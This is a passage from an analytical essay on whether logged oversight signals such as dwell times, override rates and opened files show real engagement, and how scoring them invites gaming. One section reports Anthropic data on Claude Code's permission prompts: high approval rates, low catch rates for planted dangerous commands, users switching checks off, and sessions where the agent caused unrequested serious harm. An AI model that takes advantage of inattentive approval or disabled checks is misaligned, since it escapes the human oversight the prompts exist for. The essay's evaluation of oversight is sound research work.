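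*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of the alerts doctors see when they enter orders by computer. Depending on the study, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. When experts checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' records, they judged from 29.4% to 100% to be appropriate. Experts approved at least 63.4% of overrides of allergy alerts in every study that checked them, but from 0% to 95% of overrides of drug interaction alerts.

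The lowest overall figure comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which examined alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78.2% of these alerts, and only 85 of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate. The 25 heaviest overriders rejected 95.0% of their alerts and the rest rejected 78.9%, but the second group's overrides were only slightly better.

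Doctors in an emergency department in Seoul overrode alerts even more often, and were nearly always right to. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review the records behind 382 alerts. The panel judged only 28 of the alerts appropriate for the patient.

| Alert | Doctor overrode it | Doctor followed it | Response unclear |
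|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate (28) | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Inappropriate (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and 92.7% of the alerts were inappropriate. Although these rates nearly match, the doctors overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that they should have heeded, so the override rate alone would have hidden their poor judgment on the alerts that mattered. Park and colleagues suggest that the doctors had learned to dismiss useful alerts because they saw so many useless ones.

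The numbers are less reliable than they look, because Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, and the panel members did not agree closely with one another, particularly about whether a doctor's response had been right. More seriously, the hospital's log often recorded overrides as acceptances. It listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted because the doctor had changed or cancelled the order, but the panel found that doctors had often placed the same order for the same patient again within 48 hours. Counting those cases as overrides raised the number of overrides from 200 to 355, which means that the log was wrong about 155 of the 182 acceptances. These errors arose without any intent to deceive, because the log recorded each click separately and the doctors' decisions took several clicks.

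### Approving 97%, catching 13.6%

With Claude Code, dangerous outputs are presumably rare, so the 97% approval rate for its permission prompts is even less informative. Anthropic also ran the dangerous commands from its experiment through the automated classifier it wanted to replace the prompts with. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), while testers blocked 13.6%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, so they would have added very little as a second check.

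The design supports little more than a comparison of catch rates. The research vendor changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it did no damage. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often people or the classifier would block a harmless one. Anthropic also reports no decision times. Because the vendor knew which prompt was dangerous, these could have shown whether the testers who caught it had looked for longer.

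Approval rates are a poor guide to catch rates when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 1,000 contains a dangerous command. If two users treat harmless commands identically, but one catches every dangerous command and the other catches none, their approval rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point. Even a slight difference in how they treat harmless commands would hide that gap.

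The previous formula's upper limit on the catch rate doesn't help here. A 3% rejection rate would prove that users catch at most 13.6% of dangerous commands only if at least 22% of all commands were dangerous, and few people would keep using such a tool. Anthropic had to plant a known error to measure how often people catch one, and the result doesn't apply directly to the users behind the 97% approval rate, because those users were different people working on their own projects.

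The 97% also leaves out anyone who had stopped seeing prompts, so the least attentive users may be missing from it. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched to a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some of these users may have sensibly decided to let safe commands through and save their attention for plans, of which users reject 39%. But that higher rate doesn't prove good judgment, because Anthropic did not count how many of the rejected plans were bad.

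Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because a language model graded the harm and the people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### Opening the evidence

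There is less research on opened documents than on time or overrides, and none of the studies here directly compares an overseer's clicks with what the overseer understood. The main argument for the signal is what happens when documents go unopened, as with the officer who never sees the payslips. NCME lists failing to click on necessary links and failing to scroll to the bottom of a page among possible signs of low effort. The Allegheny call workers could correct the tool partly because the county's data system still held the right information, although De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report which records the workers opened.

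The German reading test offers the closest check on the opposite claim, that opening a document shows engagement. Each question had its own page, and test-takers could click back to the text it referred to. Welling and colleagues expected this click to be a sign of effort, since someone who returns to the text has presumably read the question and wants more information. Test-takers went back at least once for about a third of their answers. The correlation between going back and answering correctly was 0.01, practically zero.

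The link with effort was no clearer. Test-takers had returned to the text for 33.7% of the answers that the model classed as engaged and 26.0% of those it classed as disengaged, a small difference in the expected direction. But among answers with the same time on the question page, the model was more likely to class an answer as disengaged if the test-taker had gone back to the text. Welling and colleagues suggest that some people were navigating aimlessly. Adding the clicks to the model barely changed its estimates of anyone's reading ability.

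Consulting the text may still have helped. People probably went back more often when a question was hard or when they had forgotten the passage, which would hide any benefit, much as difficult scans may hide the benefit of time. The test also showed the text before the questions, so a click usually recorded a second look, whereas an officer who never opens the payslips has not seen them at all. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that extra clicks show extra judgment, but it has little bearing on cases where an officer opens nothing.

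Many people who open a document read only part of it. *Clinicians' Behavior Toward Radiology Reports*, a survey at one hospital, found that 43.9% of physicians read only the conclusion of a radiology report or skimmed it for relevant findings. Skimming can be efficient, but 36.5% of those surveyed said they had more than once made an error that careful reading would have prevented. The sample was small and the physicians were describing their own habits, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

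Even a perfect record of where people looked would not show whether they judged correctly, because eye-tracking shows that they can look at a problem and still miss it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes three types of error that researchers use to classify missed abnormalities on scans. In a search error, the reader never looks at the abnormality. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it only briefly. In a decision error, the reader looks for longer and still does not report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that in early work on lung nodules, which set the line between a brief and a longer look at 0.6 seconds, about 30% of misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors.

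Evidence-opening can reveal only something like the first kind of miss, and only crudely, because a click shows that a file was on the screen but not where the officer looked. The radiologists' other misses, about 70% of the total, happened while they were looking straight at the nodule. The proportion could be quite different for payslips, since reading figures is not the same task as searching an image. But an officer can open the right payslip, look at the right line, and still fail to notice that the software has averaged it.

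## Why would scoring a signal make it less informative?

Hardly anyone in those studies stood to gain from a longer dwell time or a higher override rate. Once a certificate or a bonus depends on these figures, overseers and deployers do stand to gain, and two well-known laws predict that the figures will then become less informative. People mostly quote these laws as slogans, without explaining why a signal would get worse or when it might not.

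### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks picked the measure of the money supply that had followed incomes most steadily and made it their target for controlling inflation. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and incomes had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that this led him to tell a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on only limited observations. The popular version, about measures that become targets, is Strathern's 1997 restatement.

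The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) proposed "pessimistic laws" about government programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. When people rely more heavily on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he argued, the pressure to corrupt it grows, and so does the damage it does to the activity it measures. This claim is broader than Goodhart's law because it covers harm to the work itself as well as the number's loss of meaning.

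Some of Campbell's examples come from jobs much like a benefits officer's. When managers at an employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, interviews became quick and ineffective. When managers rated them by how many people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. Campbell also cites research on police departments that had to show they were solving crimes. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed. Campbell took this evidence seriously but described it as mostly anecdotal.

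A signal used in oversight can become less informative without the work getting worse. If the approve button stays locked for a set time, dwell time no longer shows who reads the file, but decisions don't necessarily suffer. Decisions can also get worse while the log stays accurate, as when officers stop phoning claimants in order to open more documents. The locked button is the bigger problem for an auditor, while the missing phone calls matter more to a claimant.

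Goodhart also noticed that authorities that set a target want to show they have met it, so they may be reluctant to intervene when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result. A deployer that needs good figures from its reviewers to keep a contract has the same reason not to examine those figures closely.

### When one task counts and another doesn't

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how a reward based on an accurate measure can still make work worse. In their model, a worker divides her attention among several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. Their example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing.

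The simplest version assumes that an extra hour of attention is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, so the worker gives each hour to the task that pays best. If only the measured task earns a bonus, she spends every hour on it, however small the bonus is. On a fixed salary, she has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide her time as the employer asks. The fixed-salary result also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. That seems reasonable for someone whose job is to decide whether a family keeps its income, though economic models typically assume the opposite.

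Suppose a benefits officer willingly gives her cases six hours of attention a day. She spends three hours reading documents, which the software logs, and three comparing them and telephoning claimants, which it doesn't. Neither activity is much use alone, so let the value of her work be the hours spent on each, multiplied together, which gives 3 × 3 = 9. A bonus for logged reading might persuade her to work a seventh hour, but in the model she also moves all her time to reading. Her logged hours rise from three to seven, while the value of her work falls to 7 × 0 = 0.

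A real officer would probably shift only part of her time. If she spends six hours reading and one on everything else, the value falls to 6. If she spends five hours reading and two on everything else, it rises to 10, because the extra hour more than makes up for the shift. So whether a bonus does harm depends on how much new effort it adds and how much existing effort it shifts.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage beats any bonus that rises in proportion to performance on the measured task. They also point out that an employer can encourage a task by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it. Careful review often competes mainly with speed, so an agency can make it easier by dropping its cases-per-hour target, without scoring the review. They also suggest splitting the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the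 rest to another. An agency could pay clerks by the file to assemble the documents and pay officers a salary to judge them, although a record of opened files would then reveal less about the officers.

### How gaming muddles a score

A log can also become less informative without any change in the quality of the work, because some people respond to the stakes more than others. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) describe each person by their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and their gaming ability, which is how easily they can raise the signal. As the stakes rise, the signal becomes more informative about people's gaming ability and less informative about their natural actions.

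A simplified version needs only one line:

S = *q* + *m* × *g*

Here *S* is the score, *q* is real engagement, *g* is a person's readiness to game the score and *m* is the stakes. Suppose the score is dwell time in seconds. One officer would spend 90 seconds on a case whether or not the score mattered. Another would spend 30, but is ready to pad that by 60 if the score matters. When nothing depends on the score (*m* = 0), they score 90 and 30. When *m* = 1, both score 90.

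The same thing happens across a whole office. Variance measures how much a quantity differs from person to person. If *q* and *g* are unrelated and have the same variance, gaming adds *m*² times as much variance to the scores as engagement does. Engagement then accounts for 1 / (1 + *m*²) of the variance, as shown in the second column of this table. The other columns show what happens if people who engage more also tend to game more, or tend to game less.

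| Stakes (*m*) | Gaming unrelated to engagement | Less engaged officers game more | More engaged officers game more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 75% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 57% |

The last two columns assume correlations of −0.5 and +0.5 between *q* and *g*. With a correlation of ρ, the share of variation that engagement explains is (1 + ρ*m*)² / (1 + *m*² + 2ρ*m*).

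In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) consider a negative correlation plausible among online sellers, because those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. It seems plausible for reviewers too, since an officer who doesn't read files has more reason to pad his times. In that column the score is uninformative at *m* = 2, and at higher stakes a longer dwell time would point to a less engaged officer. But the correlation could be positive if conscientious officers take the agency's targets most seriously.

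Nobody has measured *m* for overseers, so the table shows only the general pattern. It also makes the signals look better than they are, because the 100% at the top refers to engagement, not good judgment. Suppose engagement explains only 10% of the differences in officers' catch rates, and gaming is unrelated to catch rates. The score then explains 10% of those differences at *m* = 0, 5% at *m* = 1 and 2% at *m* = 2.

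In this model, the score loses information only because officers differ in how much they game it. Suppose three officers would naturally spend 30, 60 and 90 seconds on a case, and each adds 40. Their times become 70, 100 and 130. The order and gaps don't change, so an auditor who ranks the officers learns just as much. But an agency with a pass mark of 60 seconds used to fail the fastest officer and now passes all three. If it knew about the extra 40 seconds, it could raise the mark to 100, at least until the officers responded to the new mark. Locking the approve button for 90 seconds would erase the ranking, because it sets a minimum time and all three officers would show 90.

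In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to additional observers can worsen the information that existing observers get. If an agency that uses its log only to improve its screens starts sending the same log to a certifier, the log may no longer help the agency diagnose problems with those screens.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* recommends letting less depend on the score than the data seem to justify. In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, engagement and gaming are unrelated and equally variable. A naive decision-maker studies people before any reward exists, finds that the signal measures engagement perfectly, and takes it at face value, giving it a weight of 1. People then game it, and the signal explains only 50% of the variation in engagement. By the model's measure of error, the decision-maker now does no better than someone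 who ignores the signal and treats everyone as average. A decision-maker who keeps adjusting the weight to fit new data settles on a weight of about 0.68. The best weight is lower still, about 0.59, because at that weight people game less and the signal explains about 74% of the variation.

Keeping the weight that low takes discipline, because at 0.59 the data look good enough to justify 0.74. A certifier who raises the weight brings the gaming back. The remedy also needs a sliding scale, whereas the result of a pass/fail certificate depends on a single cutoff.

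### A quota for disagreement

Padding an override rate does more harm than wasting a minute to pad a dwell time, because it changes decisions about people. Suppose the software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 50 are wrong. An agency worried about rubber-stamping tells its reviewers to override 5%. One reviewer complies by reversing 50 cases at random. On average, he fixes 2.5 errors and turns 47.5 correct recommendations into wrong decisions. With the 47.5 errors he missed, that makes 95 wrong decisions, nearly twice as many as if he had approved everything.

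A much better reviewer catches 60% of the errors and overrides 2% of the correct recommendations. She fixes 30 errors and creates 19, so 39 decisions end up wrong. Her override rate is 4.9%, so she narrowly misses the quota that the random reviewer meets.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors fixed | Errors created | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
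| Reverses 50 at random | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Catches 60%, with 2% false overrides | 49 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Same reviewer, padding to a 10% quota | 100 | 31 | 69 | 88 |

The last row shows what happens if the agency doubles the quota. The good reviewer needs 51 more overrides, but she has already reversed everything that looked wrong to her. If she picks the extra cases at random, she fixes about one more error and creates about 50, leaving the agency worse off than if it had no reviewer.

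In practice she would pick the cases she was least sure about, and do somewhat better than this. But if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an override helps only when the recommendation is probably wrong, and that would be true of few of the cases she had approved. Even without a quota, a deployer in Colorado has a reason to want more overrides, since they can help it rebut the state's presumption.

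### What would it cost to fake?

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence analysed when an employer can learn something from what job applicants choose to show. *Issues in Communication Game* describes his example, in which a worker uses education to signal competence and the employer sets a salary in response. Every worker wants a high salary, competent or not, so an employer would learn nothing from a message that took no effort or money to send. Education can be informative if a less competent worker finds it harder to get. Frankel and Kartik's more exact condition is that each further increase in the signal must be easier for people who have more of the quality. The employer can then tell more competent workers from less competent ones, even though all of them may be choosing their education to impress.

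For an oversight signal, this means that producing it must be harder for someone who hasn't engaged with the case than for someone who has. The size of the reward matters too. Suppose a good record takes a careful officer 4 units of effort and a careless one 15. If the reward is worth 10 units, only the careful officer will produce one. If it is worth 20, both will, and a good record no longer shows which officer was careful.

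Dwell time does badly on this test. A careless officer can spend the minute on his phone, which is probably easier than concentrating on payslips, as a careful officer does. If the careful officer cares about being right, what she gains from reading makes up for some of the effort. A heavy caseload makes the minute harder to spare, whether the officer is reading or just waiting.

An override is even easier to fake, because a reviewer can click to override without finding an error that would justify it. An extra step can make unjustified overrides harder than justified ones. The Allegheny call workers had to persuade a supervisor, which was presumably easier with a good reason. This works only if supervisors sometimes refuse, and the extra step also discourages some justified overrides.

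Opening a document takes everyone about a second, so the click alone hardly distinguishes careful officers from careless ones. The agency could ask for a figure from the payslip, but an officer can copy a figure without thinking. If the agency asks why the figure supports the decision, answering takes more thought, unless the officer can get a language model to write the answer.

Faking long dwell times and opened files is easiest for the deployer, because one software change takes about as much work for ten cases as for ten thousand. Penalties can restore the disadvantage of faking, because they apply only to those who fake, but someone has to be able to tell a faked record from an honest one.

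Even a signal that passes the test can be wasteful. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate that a winner-take-all signalling contest among N candidates uses up (N − 1)/N of the surplus. If ten officers compete for one promotion in this way, the contest uses up nine-tenths of what they could gain.

### When a target raises real effort

Higher stakes don't always make a signal less informative. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied the ENEM, a Brazilian exam that began as a measure of high school performance and mattered little to the students who took it. Starting in 2009, selective federal universities adopted it for admissions, some immediately and others years later. Most Brazilian students go to college near home, so the same exam had high stakes for students in some states and low stakes in others. Reyes and colleagues compared how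 results changed as universities adopted the exam, among students who would probably have taken it anyway.

Some of the findings look like gaming. The gap in average scores between private-school and public-school students grew by about 10%, and scores rose especially at private schools whose curriculum was built around test preparation. But the scores also became better predictors of whether students stayed in college and graduated, with correlations rising by roughly 10–30%, depending on the outcome. This held even among students in the same college programmes, so admission to better programmes doesn't fully explain it. Private-school students improved across a wide range of skills, especially those that best predicted success in college. The results for earnings were inconclusive because the students were still early in their careers.

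The simplified model can produce this result if readiness to respond to the stakes is partly good. Suppose an observer cares about *q* + ½*g*, because half of the response is useful effort. The score then explains 80% of the variance in this sum at *m* = 0, 100% at *m* = 0.5, 90% at *m* = 1 and 64% at *m* = 2. Raising the stakes therefore makes the score more informative only up to a point. Similarly, Frankel and Kartik say in slides on their model (2020) that a decision-maker should put more weight on the data if manipulation is productive effort.

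An exam is harder to game than a review log, because the surest way to get the answers right is usually to learn the material. But exams can also fail when there is a shortcut. Campbell describes an American programme in Texarkana where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught pupils the answers to items on the final test. Dwell time and clicks always offer a shortcut, because an overseer can produce them without engaging with the work. An overseer's catch rate on known errors is closer to an exam score, because the overseer has to find the errors to raise it.

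In the multitask model, a reward can also help. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that there is more reason to reward a measured task if doing it makes the unmeasured task easier. Opening payslips may be such a task. If finding and opening the file is the tedious part of checking a claim, an officer who has done that for the bonus may as well read it. Rewarding long dwell times is less promising, since waiting doesn't make the check easier. A reward also displaces less careful work when officers are doing very little of it, as when one approves a suspension in four seconds with no file open.

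Real effort can rise even as the signal becomes useless. Suppose four of an agency's ten officers open the payslips and read them, and the other six never open them. When the agency starts scoring officers on whether they open the payslips, all ten do so, and two of the six also begin to read them. The office will probably catch more errors than before. But an auditor can no longer use the log to tell which officers read the payslips, because all ten have the same record.

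## What does electronic monitoring do to people's work?

Evidence about other monitored workers can help us judge whether officers who open payslips for credit will also read them, which a model can't settle. Psychologists have studied electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to record and evaluate what workers do, since the 1980s. Logging an officer's dwell times, overrides and opened files is one form of it. However, most of the people in these studies were call-centre staff or students doing simple tasks, and deciding whether to suspend someone's benefits is a rather different job.

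### The average effect on performance

On average, monitoring seems to make people's work neither better nor worse. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Across 32 samples with about 9,500 people in all, it found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.06 to 0.03. Another 2022 meta-analysis, by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, covered more than 23,000 people, including call-centre workers, office staff and police on patrol. It also found no correlation with performance, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*.

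An earlier version of Ravid's analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), was more favourable to monitoring. It found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and how well people did their main tasks, based on 26 samples with 3,714 people. If an employer monitored half of its staff, this would mean that about 59% of the monitored workers did better than the average unmonitored one, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Even if this gain is real, it is too small to make a generally careless group of reviewers careful.

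An average near zero can hide gains in some workplaces and losses in others. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies across studies with a standard deviation of 0.10, so about 95% of true correlations would lie between −0.21 and 0.19. In a review of the field, *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König (2024) suggests that monitoring may have opposite effects that cancel each other out.

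Liu and colleagues tested a version of this idea in an online experiment with 240 people, a survey of 224 and a ten-day diary study of 96. They argue that monitoring makes workers feel that their employer treats them as objects. This feeling can lead to hostility, which is associated with rudeness to colleagues and worse work, or to attempts to tackle the problem, which are associated with better work. The results supported both paths, and workers who had individually negotiated opportunities for development were more likely to respond constructively. In a benefits office, scoring might therefore make some officers more careful and others more resentful, with little change in the office's average performance.

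None of this research studied conditions that closely resemble certification. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues analysed date from 2009 or earlier, and 24 of the 32 performance samples came from laboratories. They describe one laboratory experiment in which students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes and another in which students made paper aeroplanes. Many such experiments attach no consequences to the result, while a deployer that fails certification could lose a contract. Only four performance samples, with 334 people in total, came from studies that set a performance target. The correlation in those samples was also −0.01, but that is too little data to show what people do when their jobs depend on the record.

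Evidence from real workplaces has long been scarce. In a separate Scientific American article, the researcher Lamar Pierce recalls that he and a colleague named Snow couldn't explain the result of their paper on tracking workers. He says a top journal published it anyway because "there's still so little evidence about whether [tracking] works at all".

### Stress and rule-breaking

The evidence on stress is more consistent. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, and Ravid and colleagues' 2020 analysis found one of 0.19. In Siegel and colleagues' data, the correlation was absent in laboratory studies but was 0.16 in field studies, so short experiments probably miss much of the strain. The effects are small, but a monitored worker may experience them for hours a day over many years. Neither analysis tested whether stressed workers overlook more errors,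 which an agency would most need to know about its reviewers.

Monitoring is also associated with slightly more misconduct. Across 11 samples with 2,815 people, Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and counterproductive work behaviour, which includes working less than agreed, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues. One explanation is that workers take monitoring as a sign of distrust and feel entitled to give less in return.

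That correlation is weak evidence that monitoring causes misconduct. Only one of the studies behind it took place in a laboratory, and most field studies of monitoring don't assign it at random, so employers may monitor more closely where they already have trouble. The studies also measured misconduct by asking workers or their colleagues, and people who resent being watched may be more willing to admit to slacking. Still, the result counts against the assumption that monitored workers will at least follow the rules.

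Some workers follow the letter of the rules but fake the activity being measured. Scientific American describes a simple form of this performed engagement, in which people tap their keyboards now and then while reading a book at lunch so that the software registers activity. Ravid thinks such workarounds partly explain why monitoring doesn't improve performance, but neither his 2020 analysis nor the one by Siegel and colleagues estimates how common they are.

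### Purpose, openness and access

Much of the disagreement between studies could come from differences in the monitoring itself. In a 2020 analysis, Ravid and colleagues sorted studies by what workers had been told the monitoring was for.

| Stated purpose | Samples | Correlation with task performance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration or safety | 10 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.36 |
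| Appraisal, loss prevention or profit | 11 | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.17 |
| None | 8 | −0.05 | −0.17 to 0.07 |

The administrative category includes keeping records for legal reasons, which is how a deployer might describe a review log. Once a supervisor uses the log to compare officers, it belongs in the appraisal category. In the table, workers seem to do better when they know what the monitoring is for, but the intervals overlap, and Siegel and colleagues did not find the same pattern. In their data, the correlation with how well people worked was −0.04 for monitoring for performance and 0.03 for monitoring without an explanation. The idea that a good purpose protects performance is therefore plausible but unproven.

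What the employer records may also matter. In the 2020 analysis, monitoring of the task itself, such as typing speed, had almost no correlation with task performance (0.01 across 16 samples). A record of dwell times and clicks is this kind of monitoring. Monitoring of the person, such as video or location tracking, had a correlation of 0.19 across 11 samples. More intrusive monitoring also went with worse performance (−0.22). Ravid and colleagues counted monitoring as more intrusive if it covered more kinds of behaviour, identified individuals more closely or gave workers less control. This result comes from only six samples and its interval almost reaches zero, but it is a reason to hesitate before adding more signals to a log that already has three.

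Researchers often recommend transparency, and workers seem to prefer it. Ravid and colleagues found that more open monitoring was associated with better attitudes towards work (0.24) and greater job satisfaction (0.38). But only two samples compared task performance under more and less open monitoring, which was too few to analyse. The case for transparency therefore rests mostly on fairness and morale.

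Employers might also expect feedback to help. Carroll (2006), an early meta-analysis, found that performance rose with monitoring that gave workers feedback. Siegel and colleagues found a weaker relationship (0.05), with an interval that included zero. In their samples with feedback, monitoring correlated with stress at 0.27 and with job satisfaction at −0.31. They suspect that much of the feedback was uninformative, such as a count of work done. Telling an officer that her average review took 48 seconds would be similarly uninformative, because she couldn't learn from it which claim she got wrong.

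FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) describes an experiment in which 886 people responded to workplace scenarios. They expected a greater invasion of privacy and felt more anxious about evaluation when managers had access to the monitoring data. The participants only imagined the situation, so the experiment can't show how anyone would work. But it supports the earlier suspicion that officers won't see a log as a harmless diagnostic tool if their supervisor can open it.

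An experiment with freelancers suggests that the reason workers are given for a change in monitoring can matter as much as the monitoring itself. According to Scientific American, a 2024 study looked at remote workers on the platform Upwork who had been allowed to turn their monitoring off. Top performers' productivity dropped by nearly 20% when they received this freedom without a reason, but it didn't drop when they were told they had earned it through impressive work. This is good evidence that monitoring had been affecting their productivity and that recognition could replace it, at least for people who were already performing well.

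### A gain that fades

People sometimes change their behaviour because they know someone is studying them. This is known as the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers studied productivity in the 1920s and 1930s. Reactivity is a broader term for any change in behaviour caused by measurement. Neither term explains much on its own, because someone under observation might fear punishment, learn from the feedback or want to please the observer. There is no reason to expect these responses to last equally long.

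Some of the strongest evidence in favour of monitoring comes from hospitals. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) studied whether caregivers cleaned their hands when they should, which hospital staff do less than half the time on average. The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Electronic monitoring of individuals raised compliance, and Staats and colleagues concluded that it can do so dramatically.

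KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018) reports that the gain then shrank, and three years into the project usage was back to its level in the first month. That was still better than before the monitoring, and the researchers calculated that compliance would have to keep falling for ten years to lose the entire gain. So the monitoring was worthwhile for a long time, but someone who measured it only near the peak would have overestimated its lasting benefit. A certifier could easily make that mistake with an agency that starts scoring its officers a few months before an audit.

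König expects a similar pattern in other jobs. He told Scientific American that workers may briefly improve but then get used to the monitoring and return to their normal routines. His review cites growing evidence that even police body cameras don't significantly change how officers or the public behave in the long run. The hand-washing results are more encouraging, perhaps because hospitals could see exactly which act they wanted more of.

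Some hospital units later stopped monitoring individuals but continued to monitor the dispensers, and compliance fell below its level from before the monitoring began. KevinMD interprets this to mean that monitoring had given caregivers an outside reason to wash their hands and weakened their own motivation, so they washed less once monitoring stopped. Alternatively, staff may have concluded that managers no longer cared about hand washing, or the units that stopped monitoring may have had other problems at the time.

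Whichever explanation is right, the result is a reason not to assume that a trial of scoring is harmless. Some officers read payslips carefully because a family's income depends on it. If a score gave them a different reason to open the file, and the agency dropped the score a year later, they might read less than they did at the start. UCLA Anderson Review quotes the researchers' advice that monitoring has to fit into a broader system that also includes norms, culture and leadership, but those are much harder to put in place than a logging tool.

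### When software does the assessing

An agency that logs thousands of reviews a day would probably let software score them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested whether people work differently when they expect a machine to judge them. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures each. They told about half that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and the rest that a person would. They asked both groups to be interesting, effortful and accurate, and paid a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Afterwards, both ChatGPT and human graders marked all the captions out of 9.

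| Average result | Expected a human grader | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of caption | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share of captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from human graders | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The workers who expected ChatGPT wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often, which Almog and colleagues treat as a sign of outside help. Human graders scored these workers' captions 0.10 points higher on average because the captions were longer. Graders gave about one extra point for every 100 characters, so the 22 extra characters should have added about 0.22 points. Compared with captions of the same length, the ones written for ChatGPT were therefore slightly worse. Almog and colleagues estimate the drop at between 12% and 21% of a standard deviation, depending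 on the measure of quality. Outside help doesn't explain the drop, since captions with pasted text tended to be better.

An auditor who counted characters would have concluded that ChatGPT's supervision improved the work. An oversight log could be misleading in the same way if officers open more files but think less about each. The experiment is a limited guide to overseers because everyone in it expected a grade, so it compares two kinds of assessment rather than scored and unscored work. The grade also depended on the caption itself, unlike a score based on dwell time.

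The workers who expected a human grader also said that a high grade would make them happier (4.41 on a five-point scale, against 4.09). Almog and colleagues suggest that wanting a person's approval may have motivated these workers to write better captions. If so, a supervisor who reads some of an officer's decisions could motivate her in a way that an automated score does not, even if the rating is the same.

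Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, studied outright lying in a laboratory. Participants saw a random number in private and reported it, and higher reports earned more money. A human or a machine then verified the reports, and liars risked being caught and paying a substantial fine. When participants knew how the verification worked, they cheated about equally under both. When the process was unclear, they cheated more under the machine, with fewer exaggerating a little and most either reporting honestly or claiming the maximum.

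Anyone who scores overseers by signals that are easy to fake faces a dilemma. If they publish a 60-second threshold, officers learn how long to wait, but vague rules increased cheating when a machine did the checking.

Close tracking doesn't necessarily stop people from cheating customers. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite a comparison of Uber and taxi drivers in which Uber's drivers took more profitable detours during surge pricing, although Uber could track them better. Tracking probably didn't cause the detours, since the higher fares gave drivers more to gain, but it didn't prevent them.

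Workers also tend to dislike automated judgment. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, by Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, combined 73 samples with 24,578 people and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust. These ratings don't directly measure accuracy. But if distrust leads to resentment, as in Liu and colleagues' account, an automated score meant to improve people's work could make some people's work worse.

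### Acts and judgments

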